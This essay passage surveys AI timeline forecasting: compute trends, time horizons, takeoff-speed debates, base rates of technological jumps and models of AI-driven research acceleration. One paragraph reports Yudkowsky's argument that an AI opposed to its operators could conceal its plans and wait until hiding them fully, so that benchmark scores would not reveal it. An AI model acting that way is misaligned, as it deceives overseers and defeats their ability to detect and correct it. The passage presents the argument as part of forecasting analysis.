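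Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms and differ in compute, so time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had divided its compute between size and data. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They did not consider the result decisive because it came from only two families.

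The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, which stay close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. In it, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer because models reach any given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

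Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the trend assuming no slowdown. If the time horizon doubles every 170 days, AI will be able to do month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years. But the post warns against relying on this extrapolation, partly because growth in compute would probably start to slow near the end of those four years.

The weakest part of the slowdown model is its assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. Under this assumption, even unlimited numbers of AI researchers could not speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. They also sketch a version in which research labor matters. Its forecast is the same if growth in labor slows along with growth in compute, but the delays shrink if AI systems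 add labor quickly.

The historical data can't show whether the model is right, because many other models also predict that compute and time horizons would rise together, as they did from 2019 to 2025. Since the projected slowdown starts around 2028, fast progress in 2026 is not evidence against it.

### An unknown requirement

All these calculations depend on how much computing power human-level AI would need, which nobody knows. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate with past and present forecasters, Yudkowsky argues that this makes the method useless. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how it changes the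 amount needed.

Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec defends himself by pointing out that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years.

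The arithmetic in that defense is correct, and the table above has the same property. But the defense fails if the forecaster has estimated the wrong quantity. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but for modern AI the computation needed for training is what matters. A computer doing 10 trillion operations a second would have needed about 300 years to train GPT-3.

Cotra's defenders replied that her model was meant more as an upper bound on the date than as a precise forecast. If developers could afford to train transformative AI with known methods by some year, a better method would only make it arrive sooner. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that AI might arrive by another route, but it doesn't help if known methods would fail at any affordable scale.

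Yudkowsky also tested the assumed rate against history and found two of its implications implausible. If compute requirements halve every two or three years, someone using only methods from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. Likewise, someone using the methods of 2006 could have built a program that played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players.

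He was probably right, at least about language. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the transformer alone at about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. This is strong evidence against Cotra's rate but weaker evidence against the formula, because a forecaster could have put in a higher rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls adjusting each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030.

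But if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the date depends mostly on the parameters, and people may choose them to fit a date they already believe. Yudkowsky predicted that somebody would later find that AI had developed on trend, without having been able to say beforehand which trend. The corrected version of Cotra's model is open to this criticism, because Crox chose its inputs after seeing five more years of data.

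Measurements of efficiency at old tasks also don't tell us how much compute it would take to train an AI with new abilities, such as running a laboratory. One response is to base the requirement on what current models can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it. This improves on comparing AI with evolution, because researchers can measure time horizons every few months. However, an automated coder is much less capable than human-level AI, and someone still has to decide how long its time horizon must be.

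That decision is hard because AI may not need a long time horizon to complete a long project. Cotra points out that people usually split a project of several person-years into pieces that take weeks. If AI agents could do the same, those able to finish 80-hour tasks reliably might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. The required horizon could therefore be a few weeks or much longer, and we can't tell which from the trend in time horizons.

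The date is hardest to predict if human-level AI depends on an idea no one has had yet, as it might. More money and better engines of the existing kinds would not have produced an airplane before anyone knew how to control one in flight, and there was no trend in control methods to extrapolate. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI progress had not required a new idea of this kind by 2026. It finds only two breaks in the trends, faster growth in training runs from around 2010 and faster growth in time horizons from around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and it doesn't count either as a change of paradigm. This is decent evidence about the abilities AI already has, but weaker evidence about the ones it lacks, which may require something new.

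A forecaster can reserve some probability for the possibility that human-level AI needs an idea nobody will find for many decades. Suppose the forecaster puts that probability at 20%, and the formula, with its uncertain inputs, gives a range of dates. The overall median is then the date by which the formula alone gives a 62.5% chance of human-level AI, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The median might move only a few years, but a very late arrival becomes much more likely. New ideas can also bring the date forward. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 partly because he thought researchers would find a better approach if deep learning was going to take that long.

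The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticized Cotra's model for using fixed values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. Using fixed values led the model to give less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Letting the rate of algorithmic progress range up to threefold a year would have shown how much the forecast depended on that rate.

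### How well trends have predicted recent progress

We can't yet check forecasts of human-level AI, but we can check forecasts of smaller milestones. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

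Todd's errors are the most useful part for anyone extrapolating a trend. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. But AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025.

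He gives two main reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. Second, he had misread how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first rise and expects two more points will forecast much too slow an increase.

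His results favor the recent trend over the long-run average for forecasts of a year or two, but they don't show that the fastest forecast is best. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of extremely fast progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They also expect growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow.

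Forecasters were sometimes close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on most benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Todd's "almost everyone" is fair for the period he studied, but the errors were larger for 2026 than for 2025.

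In mathematics, trends hardly helped. At the end of 2024, the median forecast in AI Impacts' survey of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. No benchmark measured that gap, so even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have given the date.

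The same problem affects forecasts of human-level AI, possibly in the other direction. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP, even though AI did better on tests than they expected. Some work that people still do may depend on abilities that no benchmark measures, and AI could take much longer to acquire those abilities than we would expect from its test scores.

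## Judging whether human-level AI would arrive in a jump

All of these dates depend on effective compute growing without sudden jumps. If one advance delivered ten years of progress at once, human-level AI could arrive much earlier than the formula implies, and with little warning. Past progress in algorithms should help us judge how likely that is, but some records look smooth and others very uneven.

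### Smooth records and uneven ones

Grace found fairly consistent progress in chess, Go and factoring over periods of a few years. Some of the unevenness came from how progress was measured. In the Ing Cup, a computer Go contest, the winning program played strong teenagers with a handicap, and the contest could only register progress in steps of two stones. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change during another three years.

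The clearest exception was a chess program called Rybka. On one rating list, new versions of Rybka produced two large jumps, in 2006 and 2008, while twelve other changes of leader are hardly visible. On the Swedish list, nearly all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one step around the end of 2008, when the testers also switched to faster computers. The switch raised the average program's rating by 120 points. This step is apparently the jump that AI Impacts puts at a bit over five years of progress, or a bit over 250 points. If so, the faster computers explain nearly half of it, and better software accounts for about three years of progress.

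Progress on individual SAT problems was far less smooth than the averages. The solvers of 1994, 1996 and 1998 all failed to solve one problem in Marques-Silva's table within 3,000 seconds, but in 2001 it took 2.9 seconds. Some of that thousandfold gain may have come earlier, because a solver that had improved from ten million seconds to four thousand would still have exceeded the time limit. Progress in MIP software was also uneven, with some versions bringing more than five times as much as others.

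Sherry and Thompson found much larger jumps. They wrote that hardware improved smoothly, but that algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements". For example, an algorithm family whose best method took n² operations had only about a 0.5% chance each year of moving to a method that took n. But in nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, better algorithms gave a 15-fold gain on a hundred items and about a 4-million-fold gain on a hundred million.

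### One part or the whole task

These findings are compatible. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to do a task with ten parts, each taking 10 seconds, and a researcher makes one part 1,000 times faster. That part now takes 0.01 seconds, so the whole task takes 90.01 seconds and the program is 11% faster. If the improved part had been the whole task, the program would have become 1,000 times faster.

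Sherry and Thompson studied single, precisely stated problems, so their data show the full effect of each discovery. Chess programs and MIP solvers combine many methods, and Grace's SAT figures also average over many problems. Large improvements in individual methods or on individual problems can therefore produce fairly smooth overall progress.

But progress may not stay this smooth. Suppose researchers make one discovery every three years, and each makes one of the ten parts 1,000 times faster. After nine discoveries and 27 years, the task takes about 10 seconds, so the program is only ten times faster than at the start. The tenth discovery then cuts the time to a tenth of a second, making the program about 100 times faster. At the earlier rate, a speedup that large would have taken more than 50 years.

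Human-level AI might arrive in a jump if a single missing ability were holding back all the others. AI Impacts considers a similar argument about self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive alone, they may already be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they replace human drivers. AI Impacts replies that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for instance, so there will be no sudden improvement in navigation. But not every ability can help people in this way, since a computer's fast reactions are of little use to a driver who still has to steer.

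A forecaster therefore needs to know how many separate advances human-level AI still requires, and whether AI can be useful while some are missing. People have long disagreed about this.

### Many small insights or a few deep ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a dispute that Hanson and Yudkowsky began on their blog in 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to improve those same tools, in secret, until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his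 funding.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had seen a modern computer. He argued that useful tools need not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI also depends on many small insights, no single discovery will take it from well below human level to human level.

Yudkowsky thought that in Engelbart's case, the team's output didn't feed back into its own abilities fast enough. He expected a few deep insights to matter much more. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, describes the extreme version of this view, in which one key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into real intelligence, with no gradual progress in between.

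Robin Hanson calls progress that comes in big pieces "lumpy". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that research on innovation shows mostly small improvements with an occasional bigger one, and that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field if we measure it by how often researchers cite each paper. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he says he might change his mind if citations in recent machine learning were unusually concentrated on a few papers. But citations are a poor measure of how big an advance is, because they count how many researchers used or discussed a paper and don't measure how much it improved anything.

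In an essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson adds that it is rare for advances to be very lumpy, for advances to improve many abilities, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. A commenter replied that the first two probably go together. This matters a good deal if someone multiplies the probabilities. Three independent events with a 5% chance each have a 1 in 8,000 chance of all happening, but if two of them always occur together, the chance is 1 in 400.

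Evidence from language models gives each side some support. When Gundlach and colleagues removed modern refinements one at a time, most made less than a twofold difference, as Hanson might have expected. But they also estimated that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency up to 2023. That fits a few big insights much better than thousands of small ones, although the estimate leaves out most of the work on data and post-training.

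The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition was also less of a single insight than it looked. In an email that Grace reproduces, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun wrote that Hinton's team had used LeCun's "good old convolutional net". They had written a very efficient version for graphics chips, trained it on a large dataset, and spent eight months trying tricks and settings.

### Whether a slightly worse AI comes first

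Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" makes a case for gradual arrival that doesn't depend on counting insights. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI could already transform the world, so the more intelligent one would arrive in a world that was changing very fast.

Under the test he proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has been growing.

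Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that an invention nearly always has a precursor, but denied that the precursor has to be nearly as useful. The first nuclear reactor produced hardly any power an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, even though it was already close to doing so. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but none flew 80% as well as the Flyer. Yudkowsky also could not think of an older firm that had shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He thought AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go.

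He also rejected the economic test. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because regulation would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, achieves little if approval and manufacturing take most of the time.

So far, Christiano's argument has done better on abilities than on economic effects. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so each model had many slightly worse predecessors, and companies sold a lot of them. But Yudkowsky predicted that AI would not have a large effect on world output at this stage, and it hasn't. Christiano might have predicted the same for AI this far from human level, and neither kind of doubling in world output has happened yet.

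Yudkowsky's main precedent for a jump is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of what he calls a human's "brain tech", but they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Evolution works by adding relatively few genes, so a fairly small change must have produced abilities in a huge range of areas at once. An AI developer might come across a similar change.

Christiano replied that evolution did not select for the ability to build spaceships. He argued that evolution steadily improves the traits it selects for, while other traits can change quickly. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more smoothly. AI Impacts also concludes that someone who aimed for human-like success could probably make a human-like but somewhat less capable agent with a chimp-sized brain.

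Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because the result still showed that a small change to a mind can bring very broad abilities.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) objects that humans gained something chimps lacked entirely, beginning with symbolic language, and calls this a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success more to sharing ideas through language than to much greater individual intelligence. If that is right, evolution is a weak precedent for a future jump in AI, because language models already learn from the written record of human thought.

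The precedent still shows that such a jump is possible, but we can't tell from a single case how likely it is. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's reply, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, which seems about right.

### How often other technologies have jumped

Arguments like these rarely changed anyone's mind. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, called the debate disappointing for that reason and began collecting the arguments for a jump. AI Impacts found none of them convincing enough to raise the chance of a jump above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considered the question open. At the time, it had verified about five cases in which one advance was worth more than ten years of progress.

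The base rate looks higher in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. It looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and collected data on 38 related trends. It measured each advance by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

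They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred years. Many came from patchy data or unclear trends. Only 14 of those 39 were clear departures from a well-established trend, and they came from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive.

About 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump equal to over a hundred years of progress. The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so they suggest treating the results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" jump. If a third of those 12 would pass the stricter hundred-year test, as its author supposes at one point, the share falls to 8%.

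For a forecast, we need a rate over time. On average, each trend had 0.001 clear hundred-year jumps a year, which implies about a 2% chance of one over 20 years. The rate for ten-year jumps would be higher. The 2% figure is only a rough guide, because some of the trends go back thousands of years, to times when technology changed slowly and records were poor.

The kind of measure also mattered.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Trends with a jump over 10 years | Trends with a jump over 100 years |
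|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Number of books produced | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were less common in measures of how well a product did its job than in features like size. Someone can build a ship of record size without making shipping much better. This is mildly reassuring about AI, because the ability to do intellectual work is more like performance than like a single feature, but the evidence comes from only six trends.

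The cases closest to AI showed no large jumps. Between 1984 and 2018, the best rating on the Swedish list of chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet was also no more than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend was extrapolated from only two years of earlier contest data.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. Similarly, an advance that looks like a jump compared with AI's average long-run rate of progress might look ordinary to someone who believes progress is accelerating.

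Some jumps also changed the rate of later progress. In 1987, a new superconductor worked at a temperature that the earlier trend would not have reached for another 140 years. The yearly gain in operating temperature then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins. A forecaster who sees a jump in AI should therefore check whether the old rate of progress still holds before projecting it from the new level.

### Thresholds of usefulness

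Smooth technical progress can still have a sudden effect if usefulness has a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may get steadily better for years before one can reach the next island. Much intellectual work has a similar threshold, because a long task often fails if any one step goes wrong.

Suppose an AI attempts a task with 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake at each step halves every year. The table gives the AI's chance of finishing the task and the number of steps it can complete half the time.

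| Year | Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 17 |
| 3 | 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 4 | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

Someone who needs the AI to finish this task at least half the time would find it useless for four years and useful in the fifth. But the number of steps it can complete half the time simply doubles every year. (Real AI agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the actual curve would be less neat.)

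Language models have followed a similar pattern. Time horizons grew fairly steadily, while scores on individual tests rose slowly and then very fast. The rise from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath that Todd reported took about nine months. Someone watching only that test could easily have mistaken steady progress for a jump.

Famous open problems in mathematics are a stricter threshold, since nearly solving one gets little attention. AI solved one about 28 years before the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey had expected. That isn't a 28-year jump, though, because nobody had measured a trend in this ability.

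Thresholds like these probably won't make AI's effect on the whole economy sudden, because they differ from job to job. One employer may need an AI that is right 90% of the time on tasks lasting an hour, while another needs 99.9% on tasks lasting a month. If AI crosses thousands of these thresholds over many years, the total effect will be fairly smooth, because each one adds only a little. AI Impacts similarly argues that "as good as a human" is not a single threshold, since human workers vary widely in skill and an AI may beat a given person at one task and lose at another.

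Investment may also smooth out jumps in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 meters per second. Manufacturers who can reach only 100 meters per second would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so cost-effectiveness wouldn't jump, though bullet speed might. Similarly, a company that expected enormous profits from human-level AI might spend so much to reach it early that AI's abilities jumped even though its cost-effectiveness didn't.

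Yudkowsky worried about thresholds in AI that works against its operators. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of its plans would have reason to wait, but would have reason to act once it could hide all of them. A small improvement in its ability to hide its plans could then cause a very large change in its behavior. Smooth test scores offer little reassurance, because an AI that was waiting would look the same in ordinary use as one with no such plans.

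### Hardware waiting for an algorithm

Human-level AI could also arrive suddenly if the world already has far more computing power than such a system needs and lacks only the right algorithm. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010. Hardware would keep improving while people looked for the algorithm, and the first working program could use all the extra computation immediately.

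For example, suppose the missing algorithm needs as much compute as developers can afford today. If someone finds it this year, they can only just train the AI. If someone finds it in ten years and training budgets have grown fourfold every year, they can afford about a million times as much compute as it needs. They could train a far larger AI or run a huge number of copies.

Even without a long wait, a company could run many copies of a new AI at once, because training usually takes much more hardware than running one copy. If it trains the AI on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, it can start 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. AI Impacts doubts that this would cause a jump by itself, because the copies would replace slightly worse software on the same chips. So far, new language models have usually replaced ones that were only a little less capable.

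For neural networks in general, the hardware came last, decades after most of the algorithms. When hardware comes last, progress tends to be gradual, because each hardware improvement makes the known method a little more useful.

The transformer is the best example of a new algorithm suddenly letting existing chips do far more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 training budgets it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. Whether that was a jump depends on what we compare it with. Their estimates imply that all other improvements to algorithms together raised efficiency by only about 23% a year between 2012 and 2023, and at that rate a 77-fold gain would have taken 21 years. But training compute was also growing fourfold a year. If we include that growth, the transformer's gain was equal to less than three years of progress.

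Developers also raised training budgets about fourfold a year rather than using all the available hardware at once, which spread the transformer's benefits over a long period. They may have wanted to see good results at each size before paying for the next, and they needed time to build data centers and collect text.

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a discovery would have to multiply it by about 60 billion to produce a ten-year jump now. At that rate, another advance as large as the transformer would be worth less than two years of progress. A jump of a year or two therefore seems quite possible, and a ten-year jump very unlikely. A two-year jump would still multiply effective compute by 144, which could be enough to surprise everyone if AI were already close to human level.

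A ten-year jump would become more plausible if current methods stalled. Yearly progress would be smaller, so a discovery of a given size would equal more years of progress, and unused computing power could build up in the meantime. Even if investment stopped growing, the same budget would buy about 440 times as much computation after 15 years, assuming the price fell by a factor of 1.5 every year. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that human-level AI needs an idea nobody has had yet should therefore expect it to arrive later in that case, and probably more suddenly.

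## Testing whether AI could speed up its own improvement

Progress could also become very fast without any jump. If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement might help them find the next one sooner. But improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so this feedback could be too weak to keep progress going. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects, and the history of ordinary software is one of the few sources of data for it.

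### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Applied to software, it is

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. λ measures how much extra simultaneous effort helps. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation to forecast the effects of a compute slowdown, but they counted only computation for experiments as effort.

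Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips, c, stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so E = cA. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

Only A changes over time. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, progress slows down.

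Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If β = 1, r equals λ, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.125 times as long when r is 0.83. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take a little under 6 years when r is 1.2 and 18 years when r is 0.83.

(The size of these changes depends on β and λ separately. With λ = 1 instead of β = 1, the factors would be 0.89 and 1.15. Only the direction depends on r alone.)

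If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen on real chips, so r would have to fall below 1 eventually. Nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

### Returns in ordinary software

We can estimate r while people still do the research, because the equation also applies to human research. If effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times the growth rate of effort. The simplest estimate of r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

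In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied this shortcut and some more careful methods to several kinds of software. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They converted 255 measurements of its strength from rating points into speed. They measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers completed each day to check proposed changes to the program.

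Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. But the shortcut works only if both grow steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation with a model that allows for such jumps and got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below 1, but the error is large enough that r could be above 1. Because their fitted β was low, at about 0.48, each doubling of efficiency would have taken only about 6% longer than the last if Stockfish could have done its own research.

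The standard error leaves out an important uncertainty about how many rating points equal a doubling of speed. Erdil and colleagues used about 99, on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor. The estimate of r is inversely proportional to that number, so the 60 points of chess programmers' folklore would give an r of about 1.4 from the same data. The 99-point figure is probably better for Stockfish, but hippke's experiments found values from 25 to 225 points per doubling, depending on how fast the program was already running.

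For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues knew only how fast efficiency had grown on average over several years. They estimated effort from the number of people who had published papers on each subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r from dividing growth rates | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | about 1.5 years | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
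| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

A field can progress quickly without having a high r. Computer vision improved about eight times as fast as linear programming, but the shortcut gives almost the same r for both. The figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 90% a year in computer vision and 8% a year in linear programming, so effort also grew much faster in computer vision.

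One average growth rate per field is weak evidence because it isn't enough to determine the equation's several unknown numbers. Suppose a field's efficiency doubled every two years while its number of authors doubled every eight. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of authors gives an r of 4. But the gains might have come mostly from faster computers or ideas in neighboring fields, in which case adding authors would do little. We can't tell these explanations apart without data on how progress changed when effort changed.

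Erdil and colleagues had to supplement the data with assumptions, made before they looked at it, about which values of r were plausible. Those assumptions put the median for r at exactly 1, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The single data point narrowed that range a great deal, but the resulting range still depends partly on the assumptions. One data point also can't show whether the equation fits the field at all.

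SAT is the only field whose whole range lies above 1, and its data are the weakest. The time leap challenge concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional doubling of hardware every two years to get the two-year doubling time for SAT. But the challenge counted solved problems and did not measure a speedup. If SAT solvers doubled in speed every 3.3 years, as in Grace's competition data, the shortcut would give about 2.5 instead of 4.2.

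The efficiency figures for AI don't quite match the equation either. The equation calls for a measure of how much computation it takes to run an AI researcher. As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out, the computer-vision data measure how much computation it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much practice a system needs.

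The returns look much lower for the whole US economy. Productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. An earlier study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others implied 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 with their own method. At 0.25, doubling productivity takes 16 times as much research effort.

Even with 67 years of data, they could not show that research effort had affected productivity at all. Effort and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974, so the data could separate β from λ only about as well as three independent observations could. The low figure is therefore a reasonable warning that returns can be poor, but it is too imprecise to apply to software.

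Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because it has the best data, and considers the evidence for a software-only acceleration inconclusive. *GATE* cites the same research but uses a higher figure, 1.25, as the typical return for software.

### Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion

In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a study for Forethought that made the most detailed argument that r might be high enough. They begin at the point where AI can do every task in AI research. They expected that within a few years the chips used to train such a system could run millions of copies of it, compared with the hundreds of thousands of people then working on AI software, most of them far from the frontier. The copies might be slow and expensive at first, but they would get cheaper as the software improved. Eth and Davidson thought efficiency was doubling about every six months,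 and guessed that it might soon double every month or two.

They use a simple model to show what could happen next. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. In the pessimistic version, the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. In the optimistic version, the second doubling takes 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, so the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. Research gets harder in both versions, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

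Eth and Davidson started their estimate of r with the figures for chess, SAT and the other fields. They considered image recognition, with a figure of 1.4, more relevant to AI than the rest. Giving it the most weight is a reasonable alternative to favoring Stockfish, which has good data. The central estimate falls above or below 1 depending largely on whether we prioritize good data or similarity to AI.

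Eth and Davidson also estimated r for algorithms in general. In Sherry and Thompson's textbook census, the median algorithm family improved 28% a year on problems with a billion items. There is no count of the people who worked on these algorithms, so Eth and Davidson used the growth of computer science in the United States as a proxy. From 1970 to 2014, employment in programming grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

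Eth and Davidson advise readers to take this figure "with an especially large grain of salt", and it probably deserves little weight. Most programmers don't look for better algorithms, and the estimate depends heavily on problem size, even though the researchers and their discoveries are the same at every size. The median family improved 15% a year on a million items, which gives an r of about 2, and 6% a year on a thousand items, which gives about 0.9. Nearly half of the families barely improved even on the largest problems, so their r would be close to zero.

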